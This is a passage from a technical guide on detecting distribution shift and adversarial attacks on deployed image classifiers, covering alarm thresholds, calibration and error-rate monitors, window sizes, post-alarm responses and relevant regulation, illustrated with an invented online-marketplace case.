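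### Overlapping windows

The average wait of 1/α tests for a false alarm applies to windows that do not overlap. If a window of W images slides forward one image at a time, consecutive tests share all but one of their images. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, explain that if the operator keeps using the threshold that suits the first window, the average wait becomes longer than 1/α. This happens because the second window is almost the same as the first, so it is unlikely to raise an alarm if the first did not. The threshold is then stricter than the operator intended, and the monitor reacts more slowly to real changes. Once a false alarm does occur, the next few windows contain mostly the same images, so several more false alarms can follow.

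Cobb and colleagues solve this with a separate threshold h_t for each step, chosen so that

P(S_t > h_t, given no earlier alarm) = α

where S_t is the test statistic at step t. They find the thresholds by simulation, using only the N reference images:

1. Draw N − 2W + 1 of the images at random to serve as the reference set.
2. Treat the other 2W − 1 images as a stream, which gives W overlapping windows.
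3. Compute the statistic for every window, and repeat the whole simulation many times.
4. Set the first threshold so that a share α of the simulated streams exceed it. Set each later threshold in the same way, using only the streams that have not yet raised an alarm.

The thresholds change over the first W tests and then stay constant.

### Errors in a fixed reference set

A permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α on average over all the reference sets an operator might draw. But the operator draws one set and uses it for months, so an error in that set affects every test.

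For example, a monitor might compare the average of one number per image, with a standard deviation of 1, between 100 reference images and windows of 1,000. At α = 0.05, it raises an alarm if the two averages differ by more than 0.206. In about one reference set in 22, the reference average differs from the true mean by at least 0.2 by chance. With an error of exactly 0.2, about 43% of unchanged windows raise an alarm, which is nearly 3,800 a year for an hourly test. With a more typical error of 0.1, only about 0.04% do, or four a year. The false-alarm rate still averages 5% over all possible reference sets, but it can be much higher for a monitor that keeps using the same one.

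A larger reference set reduces the problem. With 10,000 reference images, an equally unlucky draw raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%. Cobb and colleagues argue for setting the threshold for the particular reference images the monitor will use. An operator can also check the false-alarm rate by running the finished monitor on clean images not used to build it and counting the alarms.

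### Testing for an accepted size of difference

Controlling false alarms does not prevent alarms about real but trivial differences. With 1,000 images on each side, the marketplace's Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at α = 0.05 raises an alarm at a gap of 0.077. With 100,000 on each side, it raises one at 0.0077, and two ordinary weeks of uploads could easily differ by that much. No two weeks have exactly the same distribution, so the test will almost always raise an alarm if the window is large enough.

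The operator can instead test whether the difference exceeds an accepted size d₀. The hypotheses become

H₀: d(P, Q) ≤ d₀ and H₁: d(P, Q) > d₀

where d is a distance between distributions. If the test does not reject H₀, the operator concludes that any difference may be within tolerance, not that the distributions are the same. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, developed a version for complex data such as images. Their distance, NAMMD, is a rescaled MMD. For a kernel whose largest value is 1, it is

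NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − a − b)

where a is the average similarity between two reference images and b the average similarity between two window images. They introduced the denominator because the same MMD was easier to detect in small samples when the images within each set resembled one another. NAMMD is larger in such cases.

A permutation test cannot supply the threshold here, because P and Q may differ under this null hypothesis and the images are then not interchangeable. Zhou, Peng and colleagues use a large-sample approximation instead. With m images on each side, the test raises an alarm if the estimated NAMMD exceeds

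d₀ + z · s / √m

where s is the estimated variability of the statistic and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. As m grows, the threshold approaches d₀ rather than zero, so trivial differences stop raising alarms. The approximation assumes independent images, which excludes overlapping windows and successive frames from one camera.

Choosing d₀ is the hard part, because few operators know what a NAMMD of 0.01 means. Zhou, Peng and colleagues suggest using the distance between a known pair of distributions. The marketplace could use the distance between its reference photographs and those from last year's phone launch, if labels showed that accuracy stayed within the margin τ. An alarm would then mean that this week's photographs differ from the reference by more than the launch photographs did.

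But distance is only loosely related to accuracy, so a different change of the same size might do more harm. The tolerance also allows attacks that affect only a small share of the images to go undetected, however large the window. In the earlier example, the gap between a window of only adversarial images and clean ones was Δ = 0.8. If the operator accepts gaps of up to 0.05, an attack on fewer than about 6% of the images stays within tolerance.

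### Thresholds based on known benign shifts

Zhou and colleagues tried a simple form of tolerance with USAD. In the experiment that compared benign windows from CIFAR-10.1 with attacked CIFAR-10 windows, they raised the thresholds of its two statistics until only a chosen share of the benign windows raised an alarm. They then measured how many attacked windows still did:

| Benign windows flagged | Attacked windows detected, PCD | Attacked windows detected, VD |
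|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.57% | 99.93% |
| 3% | 99.90% | 100% |
| 5% | 99.93% | 100% |

Tolerating the benign shift therefore barely reduces detection of this attack. But every image in the attacked windows was adversarial. USAD already missed many diluted attacks at the ordinary threshold, and would probably miss more when tolerating the shift. Zhou and colleagues leave a formal test with guarantees to future work.

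Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for frequent tests. If a benign shift like this one lasted all year, an hourly test would raise about 88 false alarms. To reduce that to one a year, the operator would need a threshold that only one benign window in 8,760 exceeds. Even a rough estimate of that threshold requires more than 8,760 separate windows, or over 438,000 photographs at 50 per window.

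Estimating a false-alarm rate near 1% takes less data. If 10 of 1,000 independent benign windows exceed a threshold, the true rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.8%. At 50 photographs per window, that takes 50,000 photographs. With one alarm in 100 windows, the true rate could be between nearly zero and about 5%. CIFAR-10.1 contains only about 2,000 photographs, enough for 40 separate windows, so many of the benign windows in the experiment must have shared images.

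Variety matters at least as much as quantity. The operator learns about only one phone from a thousand windows recorded during one phone launch. The marketplace would need windows from several launches, from Christmas and quiet months, and from changes to its own image-processing software. It would also need labels for a random sample from each period, to confirm that accuracy stayed within τ and to look for attacks. The operator can check the threshold by setting it with one known shift left out and counting how many of that shift's windows raise an alarm. If most of them do, the next unfamiliar but harmless shift will probably raise one too.

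### What share of alarms would be attacks

Once an operator has rough rates for attacks and natural shifts, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that come from attacks:

P(attack | alarm) = p_A · r_A / (p_A · r_A + p_N · r_N + p_0 · r_0)

Here p_A, p_N and p_0 are the shares of windows that contain an attack, a natural shift or no change, and each r is the probability that a window of the corresponding type raises an alarm.

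The rates below are illustrative. The marketplace tests 8,760 windows a year. Attacks affect 0.1% of them (about nine windows), natural shifts affect 5% (438 windows), and the rest are unchanged. At an ordinary threshold of α = 0.05, the test flags 60% of attacked windows and 50% of naturally shifted ones. At a tolerant threshold, it flags 50% of attacked windows, 1% of naturally shifted ones and 0.01% of unchanged ones.

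| Case | Alarms from attacks | From natural shifts | From no change | Share from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threshold | 5.3 | 219 | 416 | 0.8% |
| Tolerant threshold | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 46% |
| Tolerant threshold, diluted attacks (5% detected) | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 8% |
| Tolerant threshold, attacks 100 times rarer | 0.04 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.8% |

The tolerant threshold detects about one fewer attack a year and raises over 600 fewer other alarms. Making α even stricter achieves little, because natural shifts would still cause half of the alarms even if unchanged windows never raised one. The last row might describe a hospital where few people can send images to the classifier. An alarm there would almost certainly have a cause other than an attack, even with the same well-chosen threshold.

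The table counts windows, but natural shifts last for many windows. A new phone that stays on the market for months may affect thousands in a row. Operators should therefore estimate these rates per event and count a run of alarms from one event as one alarm.

### Cumulative sums for calibration

The methods so far judge each window by itself. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over time, which suits changes too slight to show in one window. Franck and colleagues use one to monitor calibration, which is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier gives 100 photographs a 70% probability of showing a weapon, about 70 of them show one.

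Their chart handles two classes, such as weapons and everything else, and needs the correct label for every image it includes. It works as follows:

1. Recalibrate the classifier's scores on a separate labelled set. Each score x becomes a probability p = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ), where δ shifts the log odds and γ stretches or shrinks them. The values δ = γ = 1 leave the score unchanged.
2. Choose the loss of calibration worth detecting. Setting γ = ½ in the same formula, for instance, turns each p into a less extreme probability g, which would be correct if the classifier had become overconfident.
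3. When an image's label arrives, compute the evidence W for overconfidence. W is log(g / p) if the image shows a weapon and log((1 − g) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't.
4. Update the sum: S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t).
5. Raise an alarm if S_t exceeds a limit. The limit comes from simulated labels that follow the probabilities p, and it keeps the false-alarm rate the same at every step.

For a photograph with p = 0.9, g is 0.75. The sum falls by 0.18 if the photograph shows a weapon and rises by 0.92 if it doesn't. One confident mistake therefore raises the sum about as much as five correct answers lower it. If the classifier is right nine times out of ten, as it should be, the sum drifts down to zero.

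Franck and colleagues tested the chart on CIFAR-10, with a network that distinguished vehicles from animals. Its raw scores were so overconfident that recalibration, with fitted values δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17, reduced a score of 0.99 to a probability of 0.66. They then trained and recalibrated a network without images of birds or aeroplanes. The first 3,500 monitored images contained neither, and the chart raised no alarm. From image 3,501, half of the images showed birds or aeroplanes, and the chart raised an alarm at image 3,533. The limit allowed about one false alarm per 100,000 images.

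That detection was fast, but it comes from a single run with an abrupt change. It also depended on looking for the right kind of miscalibration. Only two of four charts detected the change, so an operator who doesn't know what kind to expect should run several charts and divide the allowed false-alarm rate among them. In simulations where the predictions stayed calibrated, false alarms came every 205 to 234 steps on average, close to the intended 200. After calibration was lost, an alarm took 14 to 43 steps on average.

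The marketplace could label a random sample of 50 photographs a day and apply the chart only to those. The chart might then detect a change as large as the one in this experiment within a day. But a classifier can lose calibration and still give the same labels, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that the shift is harmful.

### Monitoring the error rate with few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, monitor the classifier's average loss directly. If every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, the average loss is the error rate. Let R₀ be the error rate before release and R̄_t the average error rate over all steps up to t. The monitor looks for evidence that

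R̄_t > R₀ + τ

where τ is again the accepted loss of accuracy.

At each step, the operator has a few labelled images and a larger number without labels. A second model guesses labels for all of them. The method estimates the error rate at that step as

w · (disagreement on unlabelled images) + (true error on labelled images) − w · (disagreement on labelled images)

where disagreement is the share of images on which the deployed classifier and the second model give different labels, and w sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose the two disagree on 12% of the unlabelled images and 9% of the labelled ones, and the true error on the labelled images is 10%. With w = 1, the estimate is 12% + 10% − 9% = 13%. If the labelled images are a random sample, the two disagreement terms cancel on average, so even a bad second model doesn't bias the estimate. A good one makes it less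 noisy.

The monitor then calculates an upper bound U₀ on R₀ and a lower bound L_t on R̄_t, and raises an alarm if

L_t > U₀ + τ

The probability that U₀ is too low is at most α₁. L_t comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds built so that the probability that any of them is ever too high is at most α₂. The probability of even one false alarm, however long the monitor runs, is therefore at most α₁ + α₂. Zhang, Cai and colleagues set this total to 0.25 in most of their experiments. By comparison, an hourly test at α = 0.05 with independent results has a more than 25% chance of at least one false alarm after six hours.

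The baseline also takes labels. With a simple bound that uses only labelled images,

U₀ = (measured error) + √(ln(1/α₁) / 2n₀)

where n₀ is the number of labelled images from before release. With 1,000 images and α₁ = 0.05, the added margin is 3.9 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 1.2. Zhang, Cai and colleagues use a more refined bound, but a small baseline set still makes the monitor less sensitive for as long as it runs.

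In one image experiment, Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 photographs gradually increased. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and a much larger network predicted the missing labels. The true average error passed the limit at about step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and an older method that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. The 15 extra images per step therefore reduced the labels needed before an alarm from about 800 to about 760, a modest gain.

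Averaging errors from the start of monitoring is a bigger weakness for long-running classifiers. Suppose the error rate is 5% for a year of hourly steps and then jumps to 25%, with τ at 5 percentage points. The average does not pass 10% for another 2,920 hours, or about four months, and the alarm comes later still. The operator can restart the monitor every month, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 25% over a year, the operator would have to limit it to about 2% each month.

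### Limits on error, limits on distance and deliberate manipulation

A limit on distance requires no labels, but it can raise an alarm when the classifier's accuracy has not dropped, as in the experiment with rotated COIL-100 objects. A limit on estimated error avoids such alarms. It can also detect pure concept drift, such as the marketplace's new policy on replica guns, if the labelers follow the new policy, but the operator has to keep paying for labels.

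Neither limit protects against a seller with one gun, but the operator can make the limit on error more useful by changing the loss. If the operator counts a missed weapon as 1 and every other result as 0, the average loss is the share of photographs with a missed weapon. The operator can then set a much smaller τ, although detecting such a small change still takes many labels.

The false-alarm guarantee of Zhang, Cai and colleagues makes no assumption about why the distribution changes, so it still holds during an attack. An alarm is correct if an attack has pushed the error rate past the limit. But the theorem requires the labelled images to be independent random draws from the same traffic as the unlabelled images, and an attacker can violate this requirement. If the labels come from buyers' complaints, dishonest sellers can flood the site with false ones. If staff label only the first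 photographs of each hour, a seller who finds out can avoid the check by uploading later. The operator should choose the images to label at random and keep the choice secret. The labels must also be correct, which is usually easy for small perturbations because a person can still recognise the gun.

If an attacker also fools the second model, the two models agree on the wrong answer and the unlabelled images show no sign of the attack. The labelled images keep the estimate correct on average, but with one label per step and a 1% adversarial fraction, an altered photograph appears in the labelled sample only about once every 100 steps. The guarantee on false alarms does not limit how long an attack can go undetected.

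The CUSUM chart that tests for overconfidence is less sensitive to attacks that only just change the classifier's decision. If an altered weapon photograph gets a weapon probability of 0.02, its correct label adds 1.83 to the chart's sum. If the attacker stops at 0.45, just below the point where the classifier would output "weapon", the label adds only 0.05. A chart that tests whether weapons are more common than predicted (δ = 2) would add 0.32 in the second case. An operator who worries about informed attackers should therefore include that chart, though Franck and colleagues did not test any attacks.

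### Window size and delay

The choice of window, meaning which images to compare, gets less attention than the choice of test. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that little research deals with window choice, even though it is one of the most important factors in detecting drift.

In their November 2026 comparison of the monitoring libraries Alibi Detect and NannyML, Almansour and Tonguz timed only the calculations and left out the time to fill the window, which depends on how fast images arrive. On a drone that takes one photograph every two seconds, a window of 64 images takes over two minutes to fill.

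In these experiments, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on one collection of aerial photographs fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on another. Alibi Detect's Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two distributions where the related Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the largest gap, detected this change in nearly all windows of 16 images. NannyML's test, based on the Hellinger distance between two distributions, missed most changes at that window size. Results varied with the network and the target collection.

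These detection rates are not enough to choose a library, because Almansour and Tonguz report them only for shifted windows. A test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. A fair comparison would first adjust each test to the same false-alarm rate on unshifted windows.

Smaller windows can detect a large change sooner even though each test is weaker. If separate windows of m images each detect the change with probability π, and the window in progress when it starts misses it, the average delay is about

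m · (½ + 1/π) images

In the experiments with fully adversarial windows, SAMMD's power was 0.292 with 10 images and 0.832 with 50, so the average detection delays would be about 39 and 85 images. But at α = 0.05, the 10-image windows would also raise five false alarms per 1,000 clean images, compared with one for the 50-image windows. The smaller windows also lose their speed advantage against diluted attacks, which they hardly detect.

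### What the software leaves to the operator

The online detectors in Seldon's Alibi Detect library update their result with every new image. They have no default expected run time or window size, so the operator has to supply both. That is sensible, because no single value could suit both a drone and a hospital. The documentation for the *Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy* detector recommends small windows for a quick response to severe drift and large ones for slight drift. Elsewhere in the documentation, Seldon explains that ordinary p-values don't suit overlapping windows, for the same reason that Cobb and colleagues give. All three researchers worked at Seldon, and the library includes their method.

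The software sets its thresholds by simulation, and the base class for detectors that use several numbers per image runs 1,000 simulations by default. For one of its online detectors, Seldon advises using at least ten times as many simulations as the expected run time. By that rule, 1,000 simulations are enough for an expected run time of only 100 steps, where each step is one image. If the marketplace receives a million photographs a year and wants one false alarm a year, it needs an expected run time of a million steps, and so at least ten million simulations. Monitoring a random sample of 100 photographs a day would reduce the run time to 36,500 steps and the simulations to 365,000.

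Detectors that test each number separately adjust for the number of tests. With d numbers per image, Seldon's source code gives each one a false-alarm probability of

β = 1 − (1 − 1/ERT)^(1/d)

where ERT is the expected run time. The code's documentation warns that this is accurate only if the numbers are independent. Softmax outputs are not, so false alarms will tend to be somewhat rarer than the operator asked for, at some cost in power.

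Seldon's *Online Fisher’s Exact Test* describes a detector for operators who have labels, which takes a stream of correct and incorrect predictions instead of images. It monitors accuracy, but it tests for any detectable drop and has no margin τ.

### A procedure for choosing the window, threshold and alarm budget

The operator can make these choices in the following order:

1. Decide what the monitor has to catch, for instance a 5% adversarial fraction or a loss of three percentage points in accuracy, and how long it may go unnoticed.
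2. Estimate what one false alarm costs in staff time, what one day of undetected harm costs, and how many harmful events to expect in a year.
3. Set an alarm budget, the number of false alarms a year that staff can investigate properly. Divide it by the number of tests a year to get α. If several monitors run side by side, split the budget among them.
4. List the windows that would fill in time. Use the 1/η² rule to rule out any that are too small for the change in step 1, and make the reference set several times larger than the window.
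5. Calculate the threshold for α from unchanged windows. Raise it if known benign shifts exceed it too often, but check that the change in step 1 would still cross it.
6. Run the monitor on several months of past images in their original order, with the final reference set, and count the alarms.
7. Add altered images to clean windows at the fraction in step 1, including some from an informed attacker, and measure the delay.
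8. Compare the yearly cost of the remaining options and choose the cheapest.

For step 8, a simple estimate is

yearly cost = (false alarms) × (cost of each) + (harmful events) × (average delay) × (cost per day)

Suppose the marketplace receives 2,400 photographs a day and has 10,000 reference images. It expects two attacks a year, each on 5% of photographs and lasting until someone notices. A false alarm costs $500 and a day of undetected attack costs $1,000. The table uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on ten outputs, with Δ = 0.8 as before and a normal approximation for its power:

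| Window | False alarms a year | Chance of detection per window | Average delay | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour (100 images) | 1 | Close to zero | Many months | Far above the others |
| One day (2,400 images) | 1 | 24% | 4.6 days | $9,700 |
| One day (2,400 images) | 3 | 33% | 3.5 days | $8,500 |
| One day (2,400 images) | 12 | 48% | 2.6 days | $11,200 |
| One week (16,800 images) | 1 | Over 99% | 10.5 days | $21,600 |

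The weekly test detects almost every attack but costs more than twice as much as the daily one, because its window takes so long to fill. The cheapest option here is a daily test with a budget of three false alarms a year, or α = 3/365 (about 0.008). Budgets of two or four false alarms would cost only slightly more.

The figures depend on guesses, especially about the number of attacks and the cost of each day an attack goes undetected. If that cost were $10,000 a day instead of $1,000, a threshold that gives twelve false alarms a year would be cheaper overall than one that gives three. The operator should repeat the calculation with high and low guesses, and again after the first year, when staff know how long an investigation takes.

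## Choosing a response after an alarm

If a new phone camera set off the alarm, the marketplace probably needs to retrain its classifier on photographs from that phone. If sellers set it off by altering photographs, the marketplace needs to stop those sellers. Either response can do harm if staff misidentify the cause. Retraining on recent images can teach the classifier the errors an attacker wants it to make, and blocking the source of the unusual images can shut out honest sellers who bought the new phone.

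Many teams decide on the response before they know the cause. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, found that the usual responses to drift included automatic retraining, while those to security problems included input filters and rate limits. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that automated responses are usually predefined rather than chosen to fit an established cause.

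### What retraining does to an attack

Whether retraining teaches a classifier the errors caused by an attack depends largely on where the labels come from. Suppose sellers have altered 100 weapon photographs so that a marketplace's classifier labels them as toys. If the marketplace retrains on those labels, the new classifier learns to repeat the mistake. If people label the photographs as weapons first, retraining may even help, because training on correctly labelled adversarial examples is a standard defence, though it protects mainly against similar attacks.

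Retraining still carries some risk when the labels are correct, because an attacker who expects it can upload images designed to influence the retrained model (data poisoning). Some poisoned images look ordinary and have correct labels, so the people labelling them would not notice anything wrong.

Updating the reference set is risky too, even if nobody retrains the classifier. If a fraction η_ref of the new reference set is adversarial, the difference between the window and the reference set changes from η(A − P), as in the earlier dilution formula, to

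(η − η_ref)(A − P)

If an automatic update draws the new reference set from images collected during an attack, and the attack continues at the same rate, new batches will have the same distribution as the reference set. The monitor will then be no more likely to raise an alarm than on unchanged images, and it may raise one when the attack stops. An operator should therefore pause automatic retraining and reference updates as soon as an alarm goes off.

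### Steps that are safe under either cause

Some steps do little harm whatever caused the alarm. The first, which any alarm justifies, is to keep the window of data that triggered it. Staff should save the original image files as well as the features, because a later investigation may need a different test. They should also save the classifier's outputs, the software versions and the account and device records.

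The next step is to check for faults in the software that delivers images to the classifier. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Faulty data was the dominant kind of failure in six of the groups. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Another spent two weeks tracing a problem to a changed setting. None of the groups came from a hospital, but the two Mayo Clinic programs that stopped receiving images had the same kind of fault.

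A quick check is to rerun some stored photographs through the whole system and compare the outputs with those recorded earlier. If the outputs differ, the software or the classifier has changed. If they match, the cause is more likely in the new images, although this check may miss a fault that affects only one file format.

Meanwhile, people can review the most unusual images before the site acts on the classifier's answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest sending flagged traffic to human inspection or to other defences. But reviewers need a limit on how many images they receive. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) warn that constant expert review is expensive and tiring, and that reviewers may disagree about what counts as correct. They argue for selective review, but note that it is still unclear which cases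 should come first.

Labelling a small random sample shows whether the classifier's accuracy has fallen. With 200 labelled images and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate will usually be between about 6% and 14%. A sample of this size can therefore detect a large drop in accuracy but not a drop of two percentage points.

If the sample shows serious errors, people can take over the affected decisions. A hospital can't refuse patients because they were scanned on a new machine, but its radiologists can read those scans without the classifier. This works whether the cause is dataset shift or adversarial perturbation, but it takes longer, as it did at the Mayo Clinic when specialists had to work without the artery-outlining program. The marketplace could limit the extra work by checking only photographs that the classifier labels as toys, if the dangerous mistakes occur among those.

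### Steps that need a diagnosis

Limiting how often a source can upload is the mildest of these steps. If the marketplace allows 20 near-identical uploads a day from each account, an attack that needs 1,000 queries takes 50 days on one account. Most honest sellers would never reach the limit. But an attacker can use many accounts, or prepare the image on another classifier and upload it once.

Blocking a source requires evidence that links it to the attack. Blocking every photograph from the new phone stops only the altered ones that come from that phone. If 30% of honest photographs and 30% of altered ones come from it, the block stops 30% of each, which is no better than refusing 30% of all photographs at random. Blocking two accounts that have uploaded disguised guns is much better targeted.

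Blocking listings also removes evidence that could show the block was a mistake, because no one can observe what would have happened to those listings. Some teams in Leest and colleagues' focus groups dealt with a similar problem by making predictions for a small share of traffic without acting on them. The marketplace shouldn't let possible gun listings through as an experiment, but people could review a random sample of the blocked photographs.

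Returning to an earlier model makes sense if the alarm began with a new release. It probably won't help if the cause is a new camera, which the earlier model has not seen either, and it may not help against adversarial examples, which often fool several networks. Staff can compare both models on the labelled sample before switching.

Retraining should come last because its effects are the hardest to trace. Data vetted for retraining has labels from people, a limit on the number of images from any one account, and no images from accounts under investigation. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that compute a digital fingerprint of the training data and the model to reveal later changes. A fingerprint can show that nobody has changed the data since the vetting, but not that the vetting caught every altered image.

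| Step | Evidence to start it | Main cost | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the window and pause automatic updates | Any alarm | Storage and privacy; useful updates wait | Delete the images after a fixed period; resume updates |
| Check the software | Any alarm | Staff time | Nothing to reverse |
| Review unusual images | An alarm that no software fault explains | Staff time; delayed decisions | Return the images to the normal queue |
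| Label a random sample | The same, or any doubt about accuracy | Labelling time | Nothing to reverse |
| Decide manually | Serious errors in the labelled sample | Slow decisions; many staff hours | Hand decisions back one class at a time |
| Slow a source | Long series of near-identical uploads | Delays for some honest users | Lift the limit |
| Block a source | Altered images confirmed by people, or strong evidence from separate records | Lost service for anyone wrongly blocked | Restore access; offer an appeal |
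| Return to an earlier model | Alarm began with a release, and the earlier model does better on labelled images | Loss of later improvements | Reinstall the newer model |
| Retrain on vetted data | A lasting natural change that lowers accuracy | Labelling, training and testing | Keep the old model and reference set ready |

The order can change in an emergency. If a hospital's classifier starts missing obvious bleeding, radiologists should take over at once, before anyone has checked the software. The table also omits how much evidence each step needs, which depends on the harm at stake. A marketplace might hold one suspicious gun listing based on a single photograph, but it should require much more evidence before closing a seller's account.

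### Tracing a shift with Causal System Maps

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a systematic search for the source of a shift. The operator first draws a map of what affects what, from events in the outside world to the final decision. After an alarm, the search goes through three views of the map:

1. The system view shows the main output of each subsystem, such as the data pipeline or the classifier. The operator looks for the subsystem whose change best explains the shift, which also identifies the team to call.
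2. The subsystem view shows the steps inside that subsystem and the settings that affect them. If a setting explains the shift, such as a new image-compression version, the search ends.
3. The environment view shows outside causes, such as a season or a product launch. The operator turns to it if the shift was already present in the first data to enter the pipeline.

In the map, each variable X has direct causes C, and the distribution P(X | C) describes how X depends on them. A shift in X can come from a change in its causes or in P(X | C). The operator can divide the shift between these explanations using Shapley values, which average the effect of replacing each old distribution with the new one over every possible order of replacement.

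For example, suppose the new phone's share of uploads rises from 10% to 50%. The classifier used to label 20% of the phone's photographs as toys and now labels 30%, while the figure for other phones stays at 10%, so toys rise from 11% to 20% of all predictions. Changing the phone's share adds 4 percentage points if we change it first and 8 if we change it second, so its average contribution is 6. Changing the labelling rate adds 1 point or 5, for an average of 3. Two thirds of the shift therefore comes from the phone's popularity. The other third could come from an update to its camera software, or from sellers altering photographs taken with it.

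The 2025 paper contains no experiments and doesn't cover image classifiers or attackers. Its example is a company that uses predictions to choose which customers receive promotions. Since sellers alter photographs before uploading them, an attack should appear as a shift in the first data entering the pipeline. If the map has no variable for attacks, the search would probably end without identifying the cause, as it would for a natural change missing from the map. A small attack during a phone launch could be worse, because the launch might seem to explain the whole shift.

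The method also needs detailed records from several teams, and only two of the seven focus groups had maps of how data moved through their systems. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that one established way of attributing a change in accuracy requires a known causal graph and labelled data from both periods. For now, the maps seem more useful for finding internal faults than for identifying attacks.

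### Alarms that nobody acts on

Finding the cause was the most commonly reported challenge in the review by Naveed and colleagues, mentioned in 31 of the 94 sources, and few tools helped with it directly. No source reported monitoring a whole system from incoming data to the final effect on users. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

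Unexplained alarms can make a monitor useless even if its statistics are correct. Nirujan and colleagues report that repeated alarms with no clear action cause alert fatigue, and that some teams start ignoring or disabling their monitors. Naveed and colleagues found complaints about poor alerts or thresholds in 15 sources. They also argue that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often leads to more investigations without improving the response.

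One financial technology team in the focus groups treats a shift as important only when several signals move together. This reduces false positives, but a diluted attack may affect only one signal. It may be better to use the extra signals to decide which alarms to investigate first. Grouping alarms from the same event also avoids repeated investigations.

The alarm message could give more help in choosing a response by listing the outputs that changed most, the mix of devices and any recent software releases. Focus group participants also complained that version records existed but were not automatically matched with shifts in the data.

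In the practitioner survey, 40% of respondents said they needed at least three days to find and fix a problem, and some needed more than a week. Teams therefore need to be able to sustain temporary measures, such as manual review, for at least a week. Naveed and colleagues recommend that new response systems start by advising staff, then act with human approval, and act without it only after they have proved reliable.

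### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act includes robustness duties for high-risk systems, but they do not apply yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the new dates given in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the main high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products. A classifier in a medical device would normally follow the later date. Moderation of marketplace photographs is not among the fields that Cuatrecasas lists.

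Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, covers natural problems and attacks in separate paragraphs, one requiring resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the other requiring measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples and data poisoning. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Neither article sets a false-alarm rate, a maximum loss of accuracy or a window size.

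The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closer to treating dataset shift and adversarial perturbation together in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. The draft recommends plans for monitoring performance, and its cybersecurity section lists performance drift as a possible result of an attack, alongside model evasion and data poisoning. It leaves numerical limits to the manufacturer. FDA guidance from December 2024 also lets manufacturers seek advance approval for planned changes to a device, including retraining. A hospital with a commercial classifier would therefore normally report a problem to the manufacturer instead of retraining it.

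The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* recommends monitoring systems in production and having ways to override or switch off any that perform badly. Its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning separates evasion, which fools a deployed model, from poisoning, which corrupts training. An altered gun photograph starts as evasion but can become poisoning if the marketplace retrains on it. Neither document gives a numerical alarm threshold, so operators have to set and justify their own.

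### An invented case from alarm to decision

The marketplace in this invented case receives 2,400 photographs a day and compares each day's batch with 10,000 reference images. It allows three false alarms a year. Its classifier misclassified 5% of photographs before release, and the marketplace accepts an error rate of up to 8%.

On a Tuesday, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for the "toys" output is 0.09, twice the critical value of 0.045. That day, 720 of the photographs come from a phone that went on sale four days earlier. Two sellers have also uploaded 31 altered photographs of handguns, all taken with older phones, but nobody knows this yet.

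Staff save the window and pause automatic retraining. They rerun 100 stored photographs through the system and get the same outputs as before. They then test the 1,680 photographs from older phones separately. The gap is 0.02, below the critical value of 0.052 for that smaller batch, so the new phone seems to explain the alarm.

The older phones do explain the alarm, but there is also an attack. Even if the classifier's outputs for altered and clean photographs differed greatly, with a gap of 0.8 between the two groups, 31 altered photographs among 1,680 would produce a gap of only about 0.015 for the whole batch, so the test on older phones could not have ruled them out.

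Staff next label 200 photographs chosen at random from the whole window. The classifier is wrong on 14 of them, or 7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 11%, so the error rate may or may not have passed the limit. Six of the mistakes are on photographs from the new phone and involve several classes. Five are ordinary mistakes on photographs from older phones. In the other three, the classifier labelled sharp pictures of handguns as toys, and those pictures come from two accounts.

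A random sample of 200 had about a 93% chance of including at least one of the 31 altered photographs, but if only one had been altered, the chance of including it would have been about 8%.

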